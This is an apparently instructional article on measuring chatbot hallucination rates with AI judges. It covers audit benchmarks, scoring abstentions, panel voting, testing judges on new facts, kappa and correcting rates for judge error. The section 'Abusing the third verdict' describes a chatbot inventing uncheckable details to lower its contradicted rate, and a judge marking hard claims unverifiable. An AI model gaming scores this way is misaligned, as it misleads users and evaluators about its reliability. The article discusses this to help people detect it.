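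| Hallucinated | No | Refuted | Shares in the toy maker Pop Mart were up 16.6% for the year, when they were down about 17% |

The central rule in the auditor's instructions is that "failure to find support is not a contradiction." To refute a claim, the auditor must open the source instead of relying on a search snippet, name the specific conflict, and use evidence about the same period. A further review compares each refutation with the chatbot's full answer. If the evidence doesn't contradict what the chatbot said, the review withdraws the refutation. An ungrounded claim then becomes unverified rather than verified, because a failed refutation doesn't prove the claim true.

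Without the second stage, every ungrounded claim would have counted as a hallucination. Between 42.72% and 91.45% of those flagged claims, depending on the configuration, would have been false alarms, because the auditor found outside support for them. The rate was highest for GPT-6 Astra running on OpenAI's Codex CLI. A strong model can get many finance facts right without looking them up, and although about 16% of this model's claims had no support in its trace, the auditor refuted only 0.03% of all its claims.

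The audit also changed the ranking. Each answer had a quality score out of 100, based on a checklist written for the question, and the audit deducted 3, 12 or 25 points for each underlying factual error, depending on its seriousness. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on the Pi harness led before the audit, but it lost 7.58 points and fell to fourth. GPT-5.6 Sol on Codex CLI lost 0.27 points and rose from fifth to first. The top four finished within 1.4 points of each other, so their order is uncertain, but the size of DeepSeek's loss is much clearer.

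Only 0.62% of that configuration's claims were hallucinated. But its answers were very long, with about 127 claims each, and 41.7% of the answers contained at least one hallucination. Both figures belong in a report, because the claim-level rate alone understates how often someone reading whole answers will encounter a hallucination.

Three senior financial experts checked the auditor. Two labelled each claim independently, without knowing which model had made it, and the third resolved disagreements.

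| Stage | Claims checked | Auditor agreed with final expert label | The two experts agreed with each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provenance | 2,126 | 92.33% | 93.13% |
| Verification | 1,372 | 91.62% | 90.31% |

The auditor did about as well as an expert by this measure. But the percentages cover all verdicts together, and refuted claims are rare, so an auditor could reach 92% and still be unreliable on refutations, which determine the hallucination rate. It helps that experts also chose between pairs of answers that the scores ranked in opposite orders before and after the audit. They agreed with the audited score 66.1% of the time and with the earlier score 19.9% of the time.

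The definition of a hallucination excludes false claims that the chatbot took from a source. The inflation figure in the table is wrong, since the book itself gives about 2.5%, but it counts as "grounded" because it came from reading notes that the chatbot had found. For Gemini 4 Argon, the auditor refuted 38 grounded claims, compared with about 45 that counted as hallucinations, so including the grounded errors would have nearly doubled its count. Zhou and colleagues do deduct points for these errors in the quality score.

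### Abusing the third verdict

If a score counts only contradictions, a chatbot can improve it by inventing details nobody can check. Suppose the teacher's chatbot adds 20 made-up details about what cardinals said to one another over dinner before the vote. All 20 are unverifiable with the evidence above, so the totals become 16 supported claims, 2 contradicted and 22 unverifiable. The contradicted rate falls from 10% to 5%, although the chatbot has become far worse, and the rate among decided claims stays at 11.1%. The problem shows up in the upper bound, which rises to 60%, and in coverage, which falls to 45%.

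A report should never publish the contradicted rate alone, because adding the unverified claims can reverse a ranking. In AgenticFinBench, GPT-5.6 Sol on a harness called DSH had a lower hallucination rate than DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on one called WorkBuddy, at 0.31% against 0.92%. With the unverified claims added, the rates are 6.70% and 2.69%. Which of the two hallucinated less depends on how many of the unverified claims are false, and a report should say so.

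A judge can also misuse the verdict by marking every difficult claim unverifiable, which ensures that it never raises a false alarm. Suppose the judge with evidence had also marked the two false claims unverifiable. The contradicted rate would be 0%, the upper bound would still be 20%, and coverage would fall only from 90% to 80%. False claims are a small part of most conversations, so coverage gives little warning of this misuse. It shows up clearly in the detection rate, provided that an abstention on a false claim counts as a miss.

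The way abstentions are scored can change a published result a great deal. The citation checker bibtex-updater detects 82.0% of false citations if its abstentions count as passes, which is the share a person relying on it would catch. The figure rises to 99.2% when Kim and colleagues leave abstentions out, as they do for language models, but this describes the tool's accuracy only on the 86% of citations for which it gave a verdict. The reminder that cut GPT-5.1's false alarm rate on newer papers to zero also made it abstain on 94% of them. Anyone comparing judges should score abstentions both ways and show the two results together.

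Fabrication is a harder problem because nobody publishes a denial of something that only a chatbot has claimed. Glockner, Hou and Gurevych (2022), in *Missing Counter-Evidence Renders NLP Fact-Checking Unrealistic for Misinformation*, found the same difficulty with human rumours. For example, no document directly contradicted the claim that making COVID-19 vaccines could kill half a million sharks, so fact-checkers showed that the claim rested on the false assumption that the vaccines contained a substance taken from shark livers.

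Glockner and colleagues studied how professional fact-checkers had refuted 75 such claims. The fact-checkers used evidence that directly contradicted the claim in only 20 cases (27%). In 49 (65%), they challenged the claim's source or the reasoning behind it, for example by tracing the claim to a satirical article. In five, they rejected the claim because no trustworthy evidence supported it. A judge that requires a direct contradiction would have left most of these claims unresolved. The claims were rumours that journalists had chosen to investigate, so ordinary chatbot errors, such as a wrong year, are probably easier to contradict.

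The remedy is to require evidence that each specific source a chatbot cites exists. When a chatbot names a court case, a paper or a Vatican document, it also claims that the source exists, and a register usually ought to list it. If a thorough search of every relevant register finds nothing, the judge can label the citation "source not found" and pass it to a person. A single failed lookup is not enough, because any one database is missing many real papers. The report should count these citations separately and add them to the hallucinations once the person confirms that the source is invented.

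The chatbot's own tool log can be stricter evidence. If the chatbot says it read an article on the Vatican's website but a complete log includes no visit to such a page, the log contradicts the claim. This check only works if the log is complete. The AgenticFinBench researchers had only part of the trace for one system, DuMate, and they warn that a missing tool result doesn't show that the system used no tools.

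*MISHAP-Bench* (2026), a test for models that process audio, has a similar rule. Its instructions tell the judge that inconclusive evidence "decides nothing", but also that no evidence excuses "invented provenance". They also let the judge mark an answer as hallucinated based on its own knowledge, even if the search results don't address the claim. For recent events, that would bring back the false alarms that the third verdict is meant to prevent.

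People can then review the claims that remain unverifiable. In AgenticFinBench, the 10% of questions with the most unverified or hallucinated claims contained between 38% and 93% of all such claims, depending on the configuration, so a reviewer can start with the answers to those questions. A random sample is enough if the aim is only to estimate the rate. Suppose a reviewer samples 200 of the 2,189 unverifiable claims in the earlier example and finds that 30, or 15%, are false. At that rate, about 328 of the 2,189 would be false, and the estimated hallucination rate would be (5,540 + 328) ÷ 85,022 = 6.9%, instead of a range from 6.5% to 9.1%.

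### When a panel splits between "contradicted" and "unverifiable"

Suppose one judge on a panel of three marks a claim contradicted and the other two mark it unverifiable. A simple majority vote would label the claim unverifiable. But the two judges who found nothing haven't disputed what the first one found, so the vote may discard the only useful evidence.

Ignoring the "unverifiable" votes is no better, because a single judge can then decide the verdict. Suppose each of three judges wrongly returns "contradicted" for 10% of the true claims that the evidence doesn't settle, and "unverifiable" for the rest. If their errors are independent, this rule wrongly marks 1 − 0.9³ = 27% of these claims as contradicted, compared with 2.8% if a majority must return "contradicted".

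Checking the evidence behind the votes avoids both problems. A "contradicted" vote without a genuine quotation becomes "unverifiable". If the quotation is genuine, the other judges read the quoted passage without seeing the first judge's verdict, as with any disputed claim. The panel returns "contradicted" if a majority now votes that the passage conflicts with the claim. Otherwise the claim stays unverifiable, as it does when AgenticFinBench withdraws a refutation.

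| First votes | Evidence | Panel's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1 contradicted, 2 unverifiable | No passage | Unverifiable |
| 1 contradicted, 2 unverifiable | A passage that a majority accepts on rereading | Contradicted |
| 2 contradicted, 1 unverifiable | No passage from either judge | Unverifiable |
| 2 contradicted, 1 unverifiable | A passage that a majority accepts on rereading | Contradicted |
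| 1 supported, 1 contradicted, 1 unverifiable | Passages on both sides | Compare dates and sources; if the conflict remains, unverifiable |

The third row overrules a majority because two judges with old training data may both reject a recent fact such as claim 20. Neither can quote a page that gives the exhortation another title, so the claim stays unverifiable. On claim 10, by contrast, one judge may find the Vatican's list of encyclicals while the other two miss it. Once those two read the list, they should agree that the claim is false.

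## Testing the judges before trusting their score

A panel of judges might flag 19% of a chatbot's claims as hallucinations. If the judges almost never flag true claims, the chatbot has a serious problem. But if they flag 15% of true claims, most of the flags are mistakes and the real hallucination rate is closer to 5%. To find out which is the case, the person running the check has to test the same judges on claims already known to be true or false.

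1. Draw claims from real conversations, both flagged and passed, and have people label them.
2. Group the claims by date, before and after each judge's knowledge cutoff.
3. Add matched pairs, each with a true new fact and a false one of the same form, and give them to the judges with and without evidence.
4. Measure the detection rate and false alarm rate in each group, and how far the judges agree with people beyond chance.
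5. Use those rates to correct the hallucination rate.
6. Save the results, and repeat the test when something changes.

The test should use the same prompt, evidence and voting rule as the real check, because changing any of them can change the error rates.

### Labelling claims by hand

Labelling only the claims a judge flags would show how many flags are right, but not how many false claims the judge missed. To test the judge for BlindToChange, Phukan and colleagues therefore drew 100 answers it had accepted and 100 it had rejected from each of four groups. One of the researchers labelled all 800 without seeing the judge's verdicts and disagreed with it on six. In the groups with indirect questions, they deliberately chose 85 of the 100 accepted answers from the kind that was hardest to judge. These answers named the person who had died or left office, usually with a note about the change.

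When a person labels equal numbers of flagged and passed claims, the results need weighting to calculate the judge's detection rate. Suppose a judge flags 1,875 of 10,000 claims, and a person labels 200 flagged claims and 200 passed ones. They find 48 false claims in the flagged sample and one in the passed sample. Each flagged claim in the sample represents about 9 claims, and each passed claim represents about 41. Scaled up, the judge caught 450 false claims and missed about 41, so its detection rate is 92%. Without weighting, the rate would be 48 out of 49, or 98%.

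That figure also depends heavily on a few labels. If the person had found three false claims in the passed sample instead of one, the estimated detection rate would be 79%. So it is worth labelling more passed claims than flagged ones, and adding some claims known to be false.

The people labelling the claims should use the same three verdicts as the judges and should not see the judges' answers. At least two people should label part of the sample independently, to measure how often they disagree.

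### Wrong labels and outdated answers

Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, tested how far older human labels can be trusted. GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash checked news summaries from two test sets, QAGS-C and SummEval, for anything the source article didn't support. Two people then reviewed cases where the two models and the original label did not all agree, covering all 41 in QAGS-C and the first 100 of 242 in SummEval.

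When both models disagreed with the original label, the reviewers sided with the models in 15 of 21 cases (71%) in QAGS-C and 55 of 63 (87%) in SummEval. Across both datasets, they accepted 43 of the 44 hallucinations that both models found in summaries labeled as free of them, but agreed in only 27 of the 40 cases where both models passed a summary labeled as hallucinated. Gemini's accuracy on QAGS-C rose from 87.7% to 96.2% when measured against the new labels.

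The method probably favours the models. The reviewers were two of the paper's authors, and they read each model's explanation before deciding. When they couldn't agree, a vote that included both models settled the label. They also didn't recheck summaries on which the models and the label agreed, so any error shared by both models and the label stayed in the data. A fairer review would hide the models' answers from the reviewers and include a random sample of the agreed cases.

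Even so, a disagreement between a judge and a label is a good reason to check the label. Kim and colleagues audited HALLMARK's labels and found 52 real papers that they had marked as hallucinated. Of these, 27 were in the main part of the test, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had flagged 19 of them. Under the old labels, those 19 false alarms would have counted as correct detections.

Correct labels can also go out of date. Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *When Benchmarks Age*, took questions whose answers change over time from five popular test sets and searched for the current answers. By July 2025, between 24% and 64% of the stored answers no longer matched. For example, a 2023 set still gave China as the most populous country, although India had overtaken it. GPT-4o-mini gave the current answer and was marked wrong on 17 to 24% of these questions, depending on the set.

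The figures include some errors by the search system, which was right on about 90% of the 105 answers that people checked. The 64% for BoolQ in particular looks too high, because BoolQ is a set of yes-or-no questions, where random guesses would disagree with the stored answers only half the time.

BoolQ supplies a passage with each question, and the passages can be outdated too. Without the passages, Qwen2.5-7B matched the current answers 2.7 percentage points more often than the stored ones, but with the passages, it matched the stored answers 12.2 points more often.

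Every label in a judge test therefore needs a date, just as the claims and the evidence do.

### Agreement corrected for chance

If 5% of claims are false, a judge that never flags anything agrees with correct human labels 95% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which Verga and colleagues used to compare their panel with human annotators, corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

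If 5% of claims are false, a judge that catches 90% of false claims and wrongly flags 15% of true ones agrees with people on 85.25% of claims. It flags 18.75% of all claims, so by chance the judge and people would both flag 0.9% of claims (0.1875 × 0.05) and both pass 77.2% (0.8125 × 0.95). Expected agreement is therefore 78.1%, and kappa is (85.25 − 78.1) ÷ (100 − 78.1) = 0.33. A judge that never flags anything has a kappa of zero, even though it agrees with people on 95% of claims.

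But kappa depends on the mix of true and false claims. If half the claims in the sample were false, the same judge would have a kappa of 0.75. A kappa from a balanced test set can't be compared with one from ordinary conversations, so a report should always give the detection rate and false alarm rate beside it. Plain agreement, such as the 92% in AgenticFinBench's expert check, also depends on the mix.

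The judge's kappa is easier to interpret next to the kappa between human annotators. The annotators who checked the search results for Jiang and colleagues reached a kappa of 0.6, usually described as moderate. If two careful people reach only 0.6 on a set of claims, the labels or instructions need work before anyone blames the judge for a low kappa.

Other models are a poor substitute for these people. Kim and colleagues had three models label 132 citations, and agreement between pairs of models, measured by kappa, ranged from 0.03 to 0.45.

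### Splitting the sample by date

A single false alarm rate can hide a judge's failure on new facts, so each judge needs separate rates for claims about facts from before and after its training cutoff. A third rate for the last year or two before the cutoff is also useful, because a judge's knowledge thins out before the published date. Judges on a panel have different cutoffs, so the same claim may count as old for one judge and new for another.

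The test set should include claims as recent as the ones the panel will check. Claude Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 did well on HALLMARK's papers from 2024 and 2025, but Kim and colleagues also tested the judges on biomedical papers, including a group from 2026. The table shows the share of real papers that each judge flagged.

| Judge | Biomedical, 2021–2023 | Machine learning, 2024–2025 | Biomedical, 2026 |
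|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.5% | 7.3% | 94.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 9.9% | 12.0% | 95.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 11.2% | 41.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.0% | 25.0% | 100% |

The biomedical subject matter can't explain the jump, since the same judges did well on older biomedical papers. In 89% of the false alarms on the 2026 papers, the judge objected to the date, for example by saying that "2026 is in the future". Putting today's date in the prompt might prevent many of these errors, but the experiment didn't test that. Someone who had only tested papers up to 2025 would have concluded that Opus was safe to use on recent papers.

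### Matched pairs of new facts

A judge that rejects every new claim can score well on recent claims if most of them are false, but not on pairs that match a true claim with a false one. For example, cardinals elected Leo XIV on 8 May 2025 and his inaugural Mass was on 18 May, so 18 May is a believable false date for his election. The table shows the correct verdicts for a judge trained before the election.

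| Claim | No evidence | News report giving the election date | Page about Leo that omits the date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cardinals elected Leo XIV on 8 May 2025 | Unverifiable | Supported | Unverifiable |
| Cardinals elected Leo XIV on 18 May 2025 | Unverifiable | Contradicted | Unverifiable |

A judge that rejects all unfamiliar claims flags both sentences when it has no evidence. A judge that treats a claim as contradicted when the evidence doesn't mention it flags both sentences in the last column. If a pair counts as correct only when both verdicts are right, a judge can't score 50% by always giving the same answer.

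A judge must not be able to pick out the false sentence without checking whether it is true. In their test of internet standards, Shah and colleagues compared documents that a newer one had replaced with documents that a newer one had only updated. They matched the two groups on title and date, but found after the runs that they had overlooked the abstracts. A replacement usually repeated much of the old abstract, while an update didn't. A judge could therefore have told the groups apart by comparing the abstracts, without working out whether one document replaced the other.

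HALLMARK has a similar weakness. A simple program that used only surface features, such as the length of the text and which fields were filled in, caught 47% of the false records and flagged 4.5% of the real ones. Changing a single detail, as in the pair about Leo, leaves fewer such clues.

The test should also include harmless rewordings. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) asked seven judges whether scientific claims went further than their evidence. Some edits to the claims changed only the style or word order, while others changed the meaning, for instance by turning a result about one river basin into a result about all basins. Human annotators decided which edits should change the verdict.

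Chen and colleagues compared the judges at settings where each kept its verdict after at least 90% of the harmless edits. On average, the judges kept their verdicts after 94.5% of the harmless edits but changed them after only 31.9% of the meaningful ones. A test of consistency alone would have made them look excellent, but a stable verdict isn't evidence that a judge has noticed the relevant detail. Judges may do better on plain facts, because a wrong date is easier to spot than an overstatement.

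Existing test sets can supply some of the cases. *Does Context Matter?* (Xu, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) introduces ContextualJudgeBench, which contains 2,000 pairs of answers, each with a source text, and asks the judge to choose the better answer. Two of its eight parts together test whether a judge can recognise when evidence is missing. The judge should prefer the substantive answer in one part, where the text answers the question, and the refusal in the other, where it doesn't.

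The best judge, OpenAI's o1, scored 55.3% across all eight parts, on a measure that requires the judge to pick the better answer regardless of which comes first. That score is old, and it includes completeness and conciseness, which don't matter for a hallucination check. The useful parts are those on refusals and faithfulness to the source.

### Correcting the hallucination rate

The next table applies the judge from the kappa example to 10,000 claims, 5% of them false.

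| | 9,500 true claims | 500 false claims | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,425 | 450 | 1,875 |
| Not flagged | 8,075 | 50 | 8,125 |

The judge flags 1,875 claims, or 18.75% of the total, and only 450 of those flags (24%) are right. Real judges can be this imprecise. In September 2026, Opus 4.7 caught 90.6% of the false citations in HALLMARK and flagged 15.4% of the real ones. At those rates, 23.6% of its flags would be right if 5% of citations were false, and 10.7% would be right if 2% were false.

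The flags can still give a good estimate of the hallucination rate. The observed rate consists of detections and false alarms:

observed rate = detection rate × true rate + false alarm rate × (1 − true rate)

Rearranging gives:

true rate = (observed rate − false alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false alarm rate)

In this example, the formula gives (18.75 − 15) ÷ (90 − 15) = 3.75 ÷ 75 = 5%, which is correct. The formula doesn't identify which flags are wrong. It is also useless for a judge whose detection and false alarm rates are nearly equal, since such a judge flags true and false claims about equally often.

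A small error in the measured false alarm rate can greatly change the estimated hallucination rate. If a test on 200 true claims finds a false alarm rate of 15%, the real rate could plausibly be from 10% to 20%. Putting 10% into the formula gives a hallucination rate of 10.9%, and putting in 20% gives a negative number. With 2,000 true claims, the plausible range for the hallucination rate narrows to about 3% to 7%.

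**A false alarm rate measured only on older facts can be too low.** Suppose the judge wrongly flags 15% of true claims about older facts and 70% of those about new ones, and a fifth of the true claims are about new facts. Its overall false alarm rate is 0.8 × 15% + 0.2 × 70% = 26%. If 5% of all claims are false and the judge catches 90% of those, it flags 0.05 × 90% + 0.95 × 26% = 29.2% of all claims.

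| False alarm rate used | Calculation | Estimated hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| 15%, from older facts | (29.2 − 15) ÷ (90 − 15) | 18.9% |
| 26%, from the real mix | (29.2 − 26) ÷ (90 − 26) | 5% |

The correction based on older facts gives almost four times the true rate. HALLMARK's figures for GPT-5.1 give an even larger error. If 5% of a set of recent citations were false, GPT-5.1 would flag about 77% of the set. Correcting that figure with the model's error rates on older papers would give an estimate of 84%.

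The safest approach is to calculate a separate rate for each date group and combine them in the proportions found in the conversations. If people have labelled flagged and passed claims from the same conversations, they can also estimate the rate directly, without relying on error rates measured on a different set of claims. In the 10,000-claim example, 18.75% of claims are flagged and 24% of those are false, while 0.6% of the 81.25% that passed are false. The overall rate is 0.24 × 18.75% + 0.006 × 81.25%, which is again about 5%.

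### Showing the judge labelled examples

Human labels can also help improve a judge that does badly. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025) presents a method called FaithJudge. The judge checks a summary after reading other summaries of the same article in which people have marked the hallucinations. The test used 75 articles with ten summaries each, so the judge could see nine labelled summaries while checking the tenth.

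With these examples, OpenAI's o3-mini reached a balanced accuracy of 84.0%, compared with 68.8% for the best result without them. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of hallucinated summaries that the judge catches and the share of clean summaries that it passes. o3-mini caught 322 of 396 hallucinated summaries and wrongly flagged 27 of 203 clean ones. A majority vote of o3-mini and three other models scored slightly lower, at 80.2%.

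Those figures leave out 84 summaries that added true information not found in the article. The judge flagged 34 of them. In a check for false claims, those 34 would also be false alarms, raising the false-alarm rate from 13% to 21%. Most of the researchers worked at Vectara, which has its own hallucination detector, though FaithJudge outperformed that detector.

FaithJudge works well when many chatbots summarise the same articles. A new conversation has no labelled versions, so the judge would have to learn from labelled examples about other subjects, which may help less.

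Labelled examples can also guide changes to the prompt. Kim and colleagues used an automatic method to rewrite the prompt for a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5. On records that the method hadn't used, the false alarm rate fell from 46.8% to 22.4%, but the detection rate also fell, from 87.1% to 74.6%. A tuned judge needs to be tested on claims set aside beforehand, because it will look better than it is on the examples used to tune it.

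### When the judge changes

Test results apply only to the prompt that produced them. In HALLMARK, rewording the prompt changed the false alarm rates of three of the four models tested by 10 to 37 points. GPT-5.1's rate fell from 58.0% to 21.2% with a shorter prompt, but its detection rate also fell, from 91.4% to 72.0%. The false alarm rate of the fourth model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, changed by only 4.3 points.

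A judge can also change while its name and prompt stay the same, as Opus 4.7 did between May and September 2026. The table also shows Sonnet 4.6's results from the same two months and the hallucination rate each judge would have measured if 5% of claims were false.

| Judge | Detection rate, May → September | False alarm rate, May → September | Measured rate, May → September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 75.2% → 90.6% | 7.2% → 15.4% | 10.6% → 19.2% |
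| Sonnet 4.6 | 78.1% → 91.6% | 12.7% → 16.1% | 16.0% → 19.9% |

A team using Opus would have seen its chatbot's hallucination rate nearly double even though the chatbot hadn't changed. Kim and colleagues attribute the difference to the hosted service behind the model name. They accessed both models through an intermediary, OpenRouter, and didn't repeat the runs on Anthropic's own service, so the source of the change is unclear.

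Moving to a new version of a model can cause larger changes. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) compared old and new versions of three models as judges of research proposals. The new Qwen model was somewhat more lenient. The new Mistral model gave 93% of the proposals the same score, although it wrote a different explanation for each one. It could still tell good work from bad on code reviews, so a judge that passes a test on one task may fail on another.

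Zhang and Yang propose testing a new judge with about 200 calls on a fixed set of items. If the judge gives nearly everything the same score, they advise against using it. If it ranks the items differently from the old judge, the old items need rescoring. If it is only stricter or more lenient overall, correcting its scores is enough. Their judges gave scores instead of verdicts on claims, but the same approach works here. A new judge that flags different claims from the old one should recheck the earlier conversations before anyone compares results from before and after the switch.

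### What to record and when to retest

The record should contain:

- the exact model version, the service that ran it and the date of each call;
- the full prompt, the settings, the claim extractor, the evidence and the voting rule;
- the test claims, with the date on which each label was correct;
- every reply from the judges, with failed requests marked as failures.

Failed requests need their own label because they can look like cautious verdicts. When Kim and colleagues ran DeepSeek-R1 on the newer papers, 151 of 448 requests failed, and the software recorded them all as "uncertain". The failures included the requests for all 148 false records, so the run gave no usable detection rate. In another test, a safety filter blocked the Claude models' replies about some virology papers, and the saved files don't distinguish these blocks from ordinary errors.

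The person running the check should retest the judges after any change to the model, prompt, extractor, search tool or voting rule. A hosted model also needs regular testing, perhaps monthly, even if no change is known. A fixed set of claims with stable answers will show whether the judge has drifted. Running the set twice on the same day beforehand shows how much the verdicts vary by chance.

The fixed set can't measure false alarms on this month's news, so each retest also needs new matched pairs about recent events. Old pairs become less useful as newer judges learn the facts in training. The pair about Leo's election is a good test for a judge trained before May 2025, but a judge trained in 2026 can probably answer it from memory.
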